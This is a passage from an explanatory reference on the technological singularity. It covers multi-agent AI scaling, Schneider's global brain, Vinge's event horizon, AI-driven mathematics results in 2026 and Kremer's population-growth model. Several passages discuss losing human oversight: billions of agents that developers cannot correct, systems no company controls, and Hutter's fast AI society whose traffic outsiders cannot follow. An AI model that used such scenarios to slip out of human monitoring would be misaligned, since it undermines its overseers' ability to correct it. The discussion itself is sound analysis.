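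They also trained small models on the same game by reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers and correct format. One model went from almost no correct answers to about 58 percent, and it began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself, although nobody rewarded this. In another version, models first learned from examples written as either dialogues or monologues, with the same problems and answers. After 40 steps of training, one model got 38 percent of answers right if it had started with dialogues and 28 percent if it had started with monologues. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

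There is decent evidence that a conversational style helps these models reason. It is less clear that the clash of perspectives is why it helps. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, which a person working alone does too. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. The rest might come from the clash of perspectives or from something else the feature does.

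The number of voices is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested their AI judge on transcripts of human debates, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge would count several voices in one person's thoughts.

Evans and colleagues go too far when they say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The interventions used small models, mostly on one arithmetic game, and the evidence linking the structure to the large models' advantage on harder problems is correlational. Kim and colleagues are more careful, and decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

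The main difficulty for the plural account is that one network produces all the voices, so the experiment doesn't compare one mind with several. If the experiment shows anything about plurality, it shows that a single model can produce some of it alone, which makes a society of separate minds look less necessary.

### Kinds and copies

"Many minds" can mean many kinds of mind or many copies of one kind. Two copies of A can do twice as much work as one, but they still score 9, 2 and 5 on the three tasks. Adding B raises the team's score on the second task from 2 to 6.

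*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for every AI system running today, developers could run more copies than there are people.

How much would the copies add? Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared groups of up to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. The agents ran on three small language models, and some had personas, which are instructions to act as, say, an expert mathematician or a careful logician. When the groups decided by majority vote, the results were as follows:

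| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models, different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Their explanation is that identical agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each independent line of reasoning uncovers 30 percent of the remaining evidence. One line leaves 70 percent undiscovered, four leave 24 percent, and eight leave 6 percent. Sixteen agents that all reason alike count as roughly one line.

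This is the best evidence here that mixing different models works better than using copies of one. But the single-model figures are averages over the three models, so they don't show that a mixed group beats copies of the best one. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and more varied answers don't necessarily bring much more accuracy. On a set of school science questions, personas made the agents' answers more varied than different models did, but raised accuracy under voting by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for different models.

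Copies can do better if they share their work before they answer. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents exchanged intermediate notes through a common memory. Adding agents helped both teams of copies and mixed teams, but mixed teams gained more from each added agent.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that large numbers of agents add speed but little intelligence. For example, if output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents. He thinks returns on the hardest problems may be even worse, so he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make one conceptual breakthrough after another.

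But speed can matter a lot. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents worked concurrently for 88 hours, which adds up to a century of work for a single agent. Even if most of that work was redundant, a result that arrives in four days has very different consequences from one that takes decades.

The distinction also raises a problem for the historical premise. Sumerian scribes, medieval lawyers and modern engineers belong to one species, have much the same brain, and differ mainly in what they have learned. If different learning makes them different kinds of mind, then copies of one AI model with different training are different kinds too, and a single developer could produce them all. If it doesn't, then human history since the invention of writing is evidence about organizing similar minds, not about combining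 different ones.

Evans and colleagues seem to accept the broader meaning. They describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results. The voting experiment with personas suggests that different instructions alone won't achieve much, though different training might.

### The global brain

Schneider describes a larger combination, in which people become parts of the system. Her argument runs as follows:

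1. AI keeps improving until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system, which can be either a savant or a superintelligence.
2. At least one such system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and is a complex adaptive system, meaning that it has many interacting parts that adapt to each other, like an economy.
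3. People become dynamic nodes of this system, which send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, the people connected in this way are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first premise is already true, because today's chatbots are savants. She thinks the third is also true, because a social media feed that learns from its users and changes what they see is enough, without brain implants. She is unsure about the second premise, partly because governments may have systems that the public doesn't know about. In January 2025 she expected it to come true within five to ten years if it hadn't already.

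The argument is valid, but its conclusion may be less dramatic than it sounds. A node is by definition something that supplies information to the system or computes for it, so the fourth premise adds very little. A node is part of the system in much the same sense that a driver is part of traffic. The premises also don't include acceleration, so a global brain could form gradually without a singularity.

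People's control over their own lives might break. When cells joined into bodies, they lost the freedom to act alone while the body gained abilities, and Schneider thinks a global brain could have a similar effect on its members. Products from rival companies might also combine into a system that none of the companies can control. People using these products might not know which systems they belong to. Evans and colleagues worry that developers can't correct billions of agents one at a time. They propose institutions with fixed roles, like judge and jury in a courtroom, that work no matter who fills those roles.

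However, Schneider's global brain need not be very diverse. One of her examples consists only of Google's services. She expects companies and governments to connect their specialized products through increasingly general AI, because general systems are better at combining information from many sources.

### Would specialists beat a general mind?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo expected the opposite. He argued that AI would be extremely specialized, as the modern economy is. Machines took over arithmetic first, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each of these abilities, rather than intelligence in general, had its own period of rapid growth. Szabo thought that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialized machines would easily beat it in the market. Like Modis, he expected every such growth curve to flatten eventually.

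A calculator is still far cheaper and more reliable at arithmetic than a language model. But the history of computing is also evidence against Szabo. As Antikythera recounts, general-purpose computers displaced special-purpose ones from 1945 onwards, and one language model now does many jobs that used to need separate programs. A general system can also use a calculator, so it doesn't have to match one at arithmetic to do an accountant's work.

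Cost is the better argument for specialists. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), three agents answered questions that required searching for information. Replacing the models in two of the three roles with ones less than half the size cut the cost by 41.8 percent and barely affected performance, as long as the larger model still did the checking. But the small models were general language models too, so this supports dividing labour by size more than by speciality. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also predicts that narrow specialists will be cheaper for some functions. It argues that human-level general AI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.

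The patchwork might not last. C, the third mind in the example, scored 10, 7 and 8, which beats the team of A and B at every task. If one developer built a general model like C, it would outperform every specialist, even when the specialists worked as a team. Specialists could then compete only on price, and price may come to matter less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar job to about $15,000 in eight years. Specialists would get cheaper too, but when both options cost very little, buyers have less reason to accept worse work.

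The developer could also train copies of its own model as specialists. The economy would then look as specialized as Szabo expected, but nearly all the specialists would come from one model. They would probably share many of that model's blind spots, so the economy would lose much of the benefit that Yang and colleagues found in mixing different models.

None of this shows that one developer will get that far ahead. The strongest models in late 2026 come from several companies and have different strengths. But the reasoning above does mean that Evans and colleagues are overconfident to call the single-mind picture almost certainly wrong.

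### An explosion located in a society

Intelligence that comes from relations between minds could still lie on a single scale, because how something comes about doesn't settle how we can measure it. A city's income depends on many relations between people, but it is one number. Yang and colleagues scored each of their groups by its accuracy, as they would have scored a single model. Evans and colleagues themselves cite a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and others that reported a collective intelligence factor in human groups, the counterpart of the general intelligence factor in individuals.

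Legg and Hutter's formula can also score a society, because it uses only an agent's actions and rewards, regardless of whether one mind or a million chose the actions. The choice of weights is equally arbitrary for a group and an individual. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, put collectives on the same continuum as single machines. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, and name groups of agents as one of four ways to reach it.

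That is a higher bar than outperforming any one person, which many organizations have done for centuries. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* holds that a distributed superintelligence already exists, because many models and agents together can do what no single model can. In that sense, an ancient bureaucracy was superintelligent too. A collective surpassing its members therefore can't be the break. For the plural account to hold, collective ability must start growing much faster than before.

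Many kinds of intelligence together could cause the break through an ordinary intelligence explosion, with a society of agents as the designer in Good's feedback loop. That would repair the weakness in his argument, which compared the machine with a single person. Genewein and colleagues treat collectives and self-improvement as separate routes that can operate together. Evans and colleagues also use the term "intelligence explosion" in their essay's title, and most of what they describe is compatible with Good's.

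The plural account would describe a different singularity if the society's abilities kept accelerating while its members stayed the same. In principle, developers could test this by freezing the models and improving only how they work together. If progress soon stopped, the earlier growth would have come from better models. The large effect of new software on the ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that a fixed model can do much better when the software around it changes, but a single jump doesn't show that such gains would continue.

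The mix of members also affects who would experience the break. Evans and colleagues expect humans to remain involved, in a society of eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents. With one trillion agents and random pairings, fewer than 2 percent of interactions would include a human. People could still hold the most important positions, as a few judges do in a large country, but their share of the population wouldn't be enough to keep them there. Like the Sumerian scribe, most people might end up doing useful work in a system they don't understand.

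## Could the limits of human understanding be the break?

If most people end up working in a system they don't understand, history may have broken for them even though nothing in the system changed abruptly. On this account, technology can improve smoothly, and the break is in human understanding. Past some point, people can no longer predict what will happen or follow what is happening. This view belongs to what Yudkowsky called the event horizon school, and it requires less of machines than an intelligence explosion does.

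### Vinge's wall

The classic argument comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, also online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He lists four ways minds greater than ours could arise. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could connect to computers so closely that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain.

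Vinge argues that progress will be much faster once such minds drive it. He compares the change to the rise of humanity. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these mental trials at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. Our models would then stop applying, because they describe a history made by human minds.

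This argument doesn't require the new minds to design better ones. Suppose biologists raised a generation of children far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and nobody ever found a way to improve on them. There would be no feedback loop, but the parents still couldn't foresee what their children would do.

Vinge does expect further improvement, because he sees no reason why faster progress shouldn't include the creation of still greater minds. But he is inconsistent about how much this matters, since he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity in one passage and an "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. The children in the example are superhuman, but there is no runaway. Superhumanity fits his argument better, since the old models fail as soon as the first superhuman minds take over.

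Vinge also says that ordinary progress, which von Neumann seems to have had in mind, would not count as a singularity. He thinks that without superhuman minds, such progress would only produce a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed".

Vinge's evidence that the break was near is fairly weak. He reports that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. He also says that radical ideas used to take decades to spread and by 1993 seemed to take about eighteen months, although he admits that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He says he would be surprised if superhuman minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

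The limits of human understanding don't prevent every prediction about what follows a singularity. A person who can't predict a chess computer's moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge himself describes life after the singularity, where minds exchange thoughts at enormous speed and copy or merge parts of themselves.

### Failing to predict

People could lose track of events in three ways. They might fail to predict what comes next, have too much to take in, or face cognitive closure, meaning that human minds are by nature unable to grasp some truth or theory. Vinge's argument conflates these, but they have different causes, and only cognitive closure would last no matter how much time people had.

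Failed predictions were easy to find in 2026. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI proved it a few weeks later, as Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* recounts. In January another mathematician, Daniel Litt, had judged that the models of the time were at about the level of contest problems. That judgement was obsolete by May, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026).

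Both men know the subject well, and Tao was wrong by more than twenty years. But experts made mistakes this large long before any superhuman minds existed. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, for example, was decades too early. A bad forecast shows that the forecaster's model was poor, whereas Vinge claims that no human model could be good enough.

Some things are unpredictable for every mind. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a simple rule for the position of an object, in metres, at each second:

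x(t) = x(t − 1)² − 1.9

Suppose the object starts at 0.5, and someone measures its position to within a ten-billionth of a metre. Their prediction stays within 50 percent of the true value for 49 seconds. If they measure a million times more precisely, the prediction stays that accurate for only 74 seconds. On average, the error grows about 1.7-fold every second, so predicting one second further ahead requires a measurement about 1.7 times as precise. Systems like this, including the weather, are called chaotic. Some researchers think that detailed local forecasts can never extend beyond about 16 days, whoever makes them.

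The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting events. If so, the limits of human understanding would not create a large gap between what people can foresee and what machines can.

Kaj Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has limits, but people may be far from them. In one forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. They also beat professional analysts with access to classified information. If people differ this much, machines could plausibly predict much further ahead than any of us. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* acknowledges that even a small lead can be enough, since a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate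 a market.

Ordinary acceleration makes prediction harder, even without superhuman minds. Suppose a forecaster can predict events only until a fixed amount of change has occurred. Each time the pace of change doubles, the forecaster can predict about half as far ahead, so the range keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

### Failing to keep up

The same thing happens to readers. Suppose that people can read a fixed number of pages a year, that AI systems write the same number in year 0, and that their output then doubles every year. In year t, people can read a share of 2^(−t) of that year's output. The table compares this share with the hyperbolic curve from the start of this reference, which becomes infinite in year 10.

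| Year | Output, doubling yearly | Share people can read | Output, hyperbolic | Share people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.11 | 90% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.2% | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | infinite | 0% |

If output doubles every year, the share halves every year. It falls smoothly, to about a thousandth in ten years and a millionth in twenty, but never reaches zero. Any year named as the one when humanity could no longer keep up therefore depends on a chosen threshold, as Kurzweil's 2045 does. The share reaches zero on a definite date only if output itself has a singularity on that date, as it does under hyperbolic growth.

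It's not obvious that readers should care about the singular date, because in the table they are worse off under the smooth curve than under the singular one until the last four days of the decade.

The share of pages is a crude measure, though, because people can choose what to read. Suppose they can read 1,000 papers a year, and that the second most important paper is worth half as much as the most important, the third a third as much, and so on. After ten years of doubling they can read only one paper in a thousand, but reading the best ones still gives them 52 percent of the total value. After twenty years they can read one in a million and get 35 percent. However, somebody has to find the best papers without reading the rest, and in practice this would mean relying on the machines to judge what matters.

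People have also never read everything. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalls asking a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics how many people in the world could understand her work, and she answered, "Maybe 20 or 30". Humanity keeps up only because different people follow different subjects. Falling behind in this sense looks more like Vinge's unabsorbed glut than his singularity.

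### Watching a faster society

Hutter imagines a more extreme version, in which a whole society of software minds runs on ever faster computers. He calls these minds insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders.

Suppose the society runs at human speed for a year, and then twice as fast each year as the year before. After ten years, the insiders have lived through 1,023 years of history. An outsider who watches recordings at normal speed has reached only year ten of that history. Hutter expects outsiders to study such recordings in slow motion for a while, falling further and further behind. Later, the outsiders' equipment would be too slow to record what happens, and they could measure only crude physical statistics. The society might even look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

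The insiders might notice only that the outside world slows down, because their surroundings speed up along with their minds. If the speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an infinite history in a finite outside time, and the outside world would seem to slow to a stop. Hutter points out that the reverse happens with a black hole, where an astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer sees them slow down and never quite disappear.

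This is why Hutter separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow extremely fast. Extra computing power could also go into creating more minds, in which case no individual would become faster or smarter, though the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen unobserved, because insiders wouldn't feel it and outsiders would lose the ability to recognize it.

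The conclusion depends on the society being fairly isolated. AI systems that do research for people have to wait for our experiments and replies, so they could easily tell that they had sped up. Compression might make the insiders' private traffic look like noise, but it wouldn't affect reports they wrote for us. Hutter mentions that insiders could feed people information as fast as people can digest it. He doesn't think brain implants would help for long, because the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was superfluous.

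After a pure speed explosion, anyone with the recordings and enough time could still understand what had happened. Scott Aaronson argued in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that incomprehensibility from speed is the only kind we should expect. He thought that AI wouldn't be to us as we are to dogs, and that we might be able to understand the future "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

### Is anything closed to us?

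Vinge calls a mind that is like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman". He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight in a thousand years. If it wouldn't, there might be "strongly superhuman" minds that we couldn't follow however fast our own minds ran.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this kind of limit its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to properties or theories if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp them. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human minds also evolved, so it would be surprising if we were the first species with no such limits.

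McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain. We can observe the brain, but we never see consciousness there, and the concepts we introduce to explain what we observe are also physical. He concludes that the link between consciousness and the brain probably has a natural explanation that we will never understand.

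The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, let alone the answer. We can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the comparison with animals, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer, and there may be other questions we can't even ask.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people universal explainers. He means that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. His case against closure runs roughly as follows:

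1. Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A person with enough time and paper can do whatever a universal computer does.
3. So other minds can have an advantage over us only in speed and memory, and we can add both with machines.
4. If there were still something that nobody could explain to us, it would have to be inexplicable, which is no better than calling it supernatural.

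Aaronson's argument also relies on computational universality. Above a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed and memory. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory, can't do some of the things that a Turing machine with unlimited memory can do. But computer scientists know of no further series of machines that anyone could build, each as far beyond the last as a Turing machine is beyond a finite automaton.

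This shows that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any calculation that a superhuman computer could. It doesn't show that the person would understand the calculation. A universal computer needs only a handful of rules, so a very patient and well-trained dog could in principle operate one by moving tokens around. That wouldn't mean the dog could understand number theory. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 by imagining a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing a word of the language. Many people reply that the whole system of person and rules understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person still doesn't, and the question here is what a person can understand.

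Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that people's ability to create explanations is itself universal. The history of science gives this claim some support. Physicists learned to use quantum mechanics by inventing new concepts, though evolution hadn't prepared anyone for it. But a record of successes can't show that the ability has no limit, since people would have no successes in areas closed to them. His fourth step also needs more argument, because a theory that people can't grasp might be clear to another mind without being supernatural.

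Computational universality settles even less about what people can do in practice. If a machine performs 10^15 steps a second, a person working by hand at one step a second would take about 32 million years to copy one second of its work. Paper can store the results, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to hold many parts of an argument in mind at once to see how they fit together.

Almost all theorems have no proof that a person could finish reading, because there are infinitely many theorems but only finitely many proofs short enough to read in a lifetime. However, this holds for a fixed set of axioms and definitions. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, and good new concepts often do the same in ordinary mathematics. A theorem whose proof is too long to read today may therefore become manageable after someone finds a better way to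 think about it.

### What mathematicians understood in 2026

Until recently, nobody could test these ideas on real discoveries by machines, but mathematics now provides plenty. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

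That is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the old record. It can't last, because the other 68 problems would run out in about thirteen months. The rate also counts only problems solved, and nobody has a comparable count of solutions people understand.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far solving a problem can be from understanding it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof on November 20, after working with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a report in *The Guardian*, the proof runs to 17 million lines, or about 250,000 pages. Reading one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year, a mathematician would need about 125 years to finish it.

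Nobody has to read it to know that the hypothesis is true. A person only needs to understand the formal statement at the top and trust the checker, which is far easier. But this kind of knowledge gives mathematicians very little of what they want from a proof. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Peter Woit makes the same complaint in *Slopocalypse* about OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October. He writes that mathematicians give each other credit for solving problems, but that solved problems are only a proxy for new understanding.

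The distinction is older than AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result properly only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous results and trusted the people who had read them.

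People have understood some of the AI results remarkably quickly. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and a Lean proof came with it.

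Two days later, Fortnow pointed readers to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). These proofs gave up some of the method's speed to make the argument simpler. Another researcher had noticed a further consequence of the result. Within four weeks, Siggy, who has a doctorate in physics rather than computer science, outlined the argument on a general-interest blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

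In another case, people built on the machine's work. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A week later, human researchers had adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). It's hard to see how they could have done this without understanding the idea.

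The ideas are often familiar, too. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he thought "could not be farther apart". In his contribution to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. But if a machine combines human tricks in unexpected ways, people should be able to follow its work once they see the combination.

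Other results are more discouraging. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the Greek summary that the AI proofs she has examined "bury the ideas themselves". Geordie Williamson contrasts two results that Alpöge obtained with AI. The first, in July, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians soon understood the counterexample, and it showed them that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. The second, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with a special symmetry, but it contained no clue to how the machine had made it.

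The Hadamard result is the best candidate for something closed to us, but a few months of puzzlement is very weak evidence of that. Fortnow needed years to understand a proof by another human. Failure can't prove that a result is closed to human minds, since the next attempt might succeed, but one good explanation would show that it isn't. The Riemann proof is already getting closer to such an explanation. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the code shrank to 300,000 lines and then, in an extreme version, to 76,000, and that some winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, are starting to understand the proof. At the original density, 76,000 lines would fill about 1,100 pages, a little over half a year's reading at a page an hour, though the shortest code isn't necessarily the clearest. Hutter's noise doesn't explain the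 difficulty in this case, because the proof was hard to read partly because it was so far from being compressed.

The evidence that people are failing to keep up is much better. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, many of them more than 100 pages long. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what they contain, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the solutions came with even a summary of the model's attempts. They estimate that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price, the next release could be ten times as large, but the number of mathematicians won't grow tenfold.

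AI can also explain proofs, and Fortnow recommends asking it for help when a reader gets stuck. But a good explanation still takes time to absorb, so this help raises human capacity by some factor without making it grow as fast as the output. If AI tutors made mathematicians 32 times as fast at understanding proofs, and output doubled every year, the gain would be used up in five years.

People might also stop trying to understand. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the exponential time hypothesis, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thought process. He sees AI taking over the solving and leaving people to verify and explain, but only "until next year". In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a mathematician from Tennessee warns that understanding could vanish because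 the profession gives more prestige to solutions. But if prestige is the problem, mathematicians can change what they reward.

Aaronson gives a practical reason to keep trying in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the new ideas in all 372 solutions if they understood them. He adds that someone might be happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. Mathematics would then keep accelerating, though humans would do a smaller share of it.

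### A horizon or a singularity?

In the usual coordinates for a black hole, the equations become infinite at both the event horizon and the centre. Physicists call the infinity at the horizon a coordinate singularity because a better choice of coordinates removes it. An astronaut falling through the horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing special there. No choice of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre. A limit of human understanding resembles the horizon because it depends on the observer, and the same history could look smooth to the minds that make it.

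A horizon can matter enormously to those who can't see past it, even if others can. The rise of humanity changed life for rabbits more than almost anything before it, even though human history makes sense to humans. So the fact that a horizon depends on the observer isn't a good reason to refuse to call it a singularity.

A bigger difficulty is deciding whose understanding counts. If one person's confusion were enough, mathematics would have had a singularity centuries ago, and every field that any of us hasn't studied would have one too. Those cases seem harmless because someone else understands the field and can take responsibility for it. A break for humanity would require events to depend on something that nobody understood or could take responsibility for.

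Falling behind gradually doesn't seem to count as a singularity, at least in the sense Eden and colleagues gave the term. There is acceleration, and the share that people can follow keeps shrinking, but there is no discontinuity. Cognitive closure would be a much better case, because there would be a real difference between the last results people could grasp and the first they couldn't. If machines then used those results to run the world, "singularity" would be a fair description from the human side, even if the machines' abilities were growing slowly. But as of 2026, there is no convincing example of closure.

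Falling behind may be more serious in other fields than in mathematics. A theorem stays proved, so mathematicians can come back to it in ten years, and in the meantime a checker can guarantee that it's true. Political and economic decisions can't be put off until people catch up, and no program can certify that an economic plan is good. A large enough backlog of these decisions could have much the same effect as closure. People could in principle understand each decision, but by the time they did, many later decisions would already depend on it.

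## Could accumulating knowledge cause a break without smarter minds?

If knowledge grew fast enough, a backlog of decisions that nobody has time to understand could build up even without smarter minds. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they can draw on far more ideas, techniques and records. A simple feedback loop may explain why this stock of knowledge has grown faster and faster for most of that time. Taken literally, the loop implies that the stock would become infinite at about the present date.

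### More people, more ideas

Unlike a loaf of bread, a recipe for bread can serve a million families, and it takes no more work to invent for a million than for one. Economists call such goods nonrival. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this idea with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population. Let p be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output. The model then has four steps:

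1. Output is Y = Ap^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The amount of land never changes, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
2. Population grows when income per person is above some fixed level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. If it adjusts at once, then p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).
3. Each person adds the same small percentage to technology, so A grows at the percentage rate gp, where g is research productivity per person.
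4. By step 2, the percentage growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology, which makes it gp/(1−α).

Multiplying this rate by p gives

dp/dt = (g/(1−α))p²

This is the hyperbolic equation from the start of this reference. Since g is constant, people don't get better at inventing things. They don't get richer either, because additional people use up every gain in output.

For example, suppose α is 2/3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds about 3 percent more people. Suppose also that 100 million people improve technology by 0.02 percent a year.

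| Population | Growth of technology per year | Growth of population per year | Years until population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.02% | 0.06% | 833 |
| 200 million | 0.04% | 0.12% | 417 |
| 400 million | 0.08% | 0.24% | 208 |
| 800 million | 0.16% | 0.48% | 104 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.32% | 0.96% | 52 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite after 1,667 years.

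The historical estimates that Kremer collected have a similar pattern:

| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

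Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death interrupted the trend, but it later resumed.

The early figures are educated guesses from archaeology, but even large errors would leave growth in prehistory tiny. It is harder to show that population caused the acceleration. Anything else that grew at an accelerating rate, such as trade or urban population, might fit just as well. Kremer replies that few economic variables accelerated this way for so long.

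The model also doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Belgium can use inventions from anywhere, so the population that matters is everyone whose ideas can reach it. A fairer test has to compare societies that had no contact with each other.

Rising seas created such societies around 10,000 BC, when they flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so probably by initial population. Tasmanians had no spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer points out that the probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120.

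But a large region also has more plants and animals to domesticate, so land area could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. The simple model also gets some population densities wrong. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, it implied a density for the Americas only about a sixth of the estimated one.

### Keeping what people already know

Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. A model in which technology only grows can't explain this loss, because it assumes people pass on everything they know.

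The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues called the way humans accumulate knowledge a cultural ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. People copy each other accurately enough for an improvement to survive its inventor, so the next person can build on it. If the copying is too poor, the improvement is lost.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of when this happens, with Tasmania as his main case. In every generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

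Δz = β(ln N + 0.58) − α

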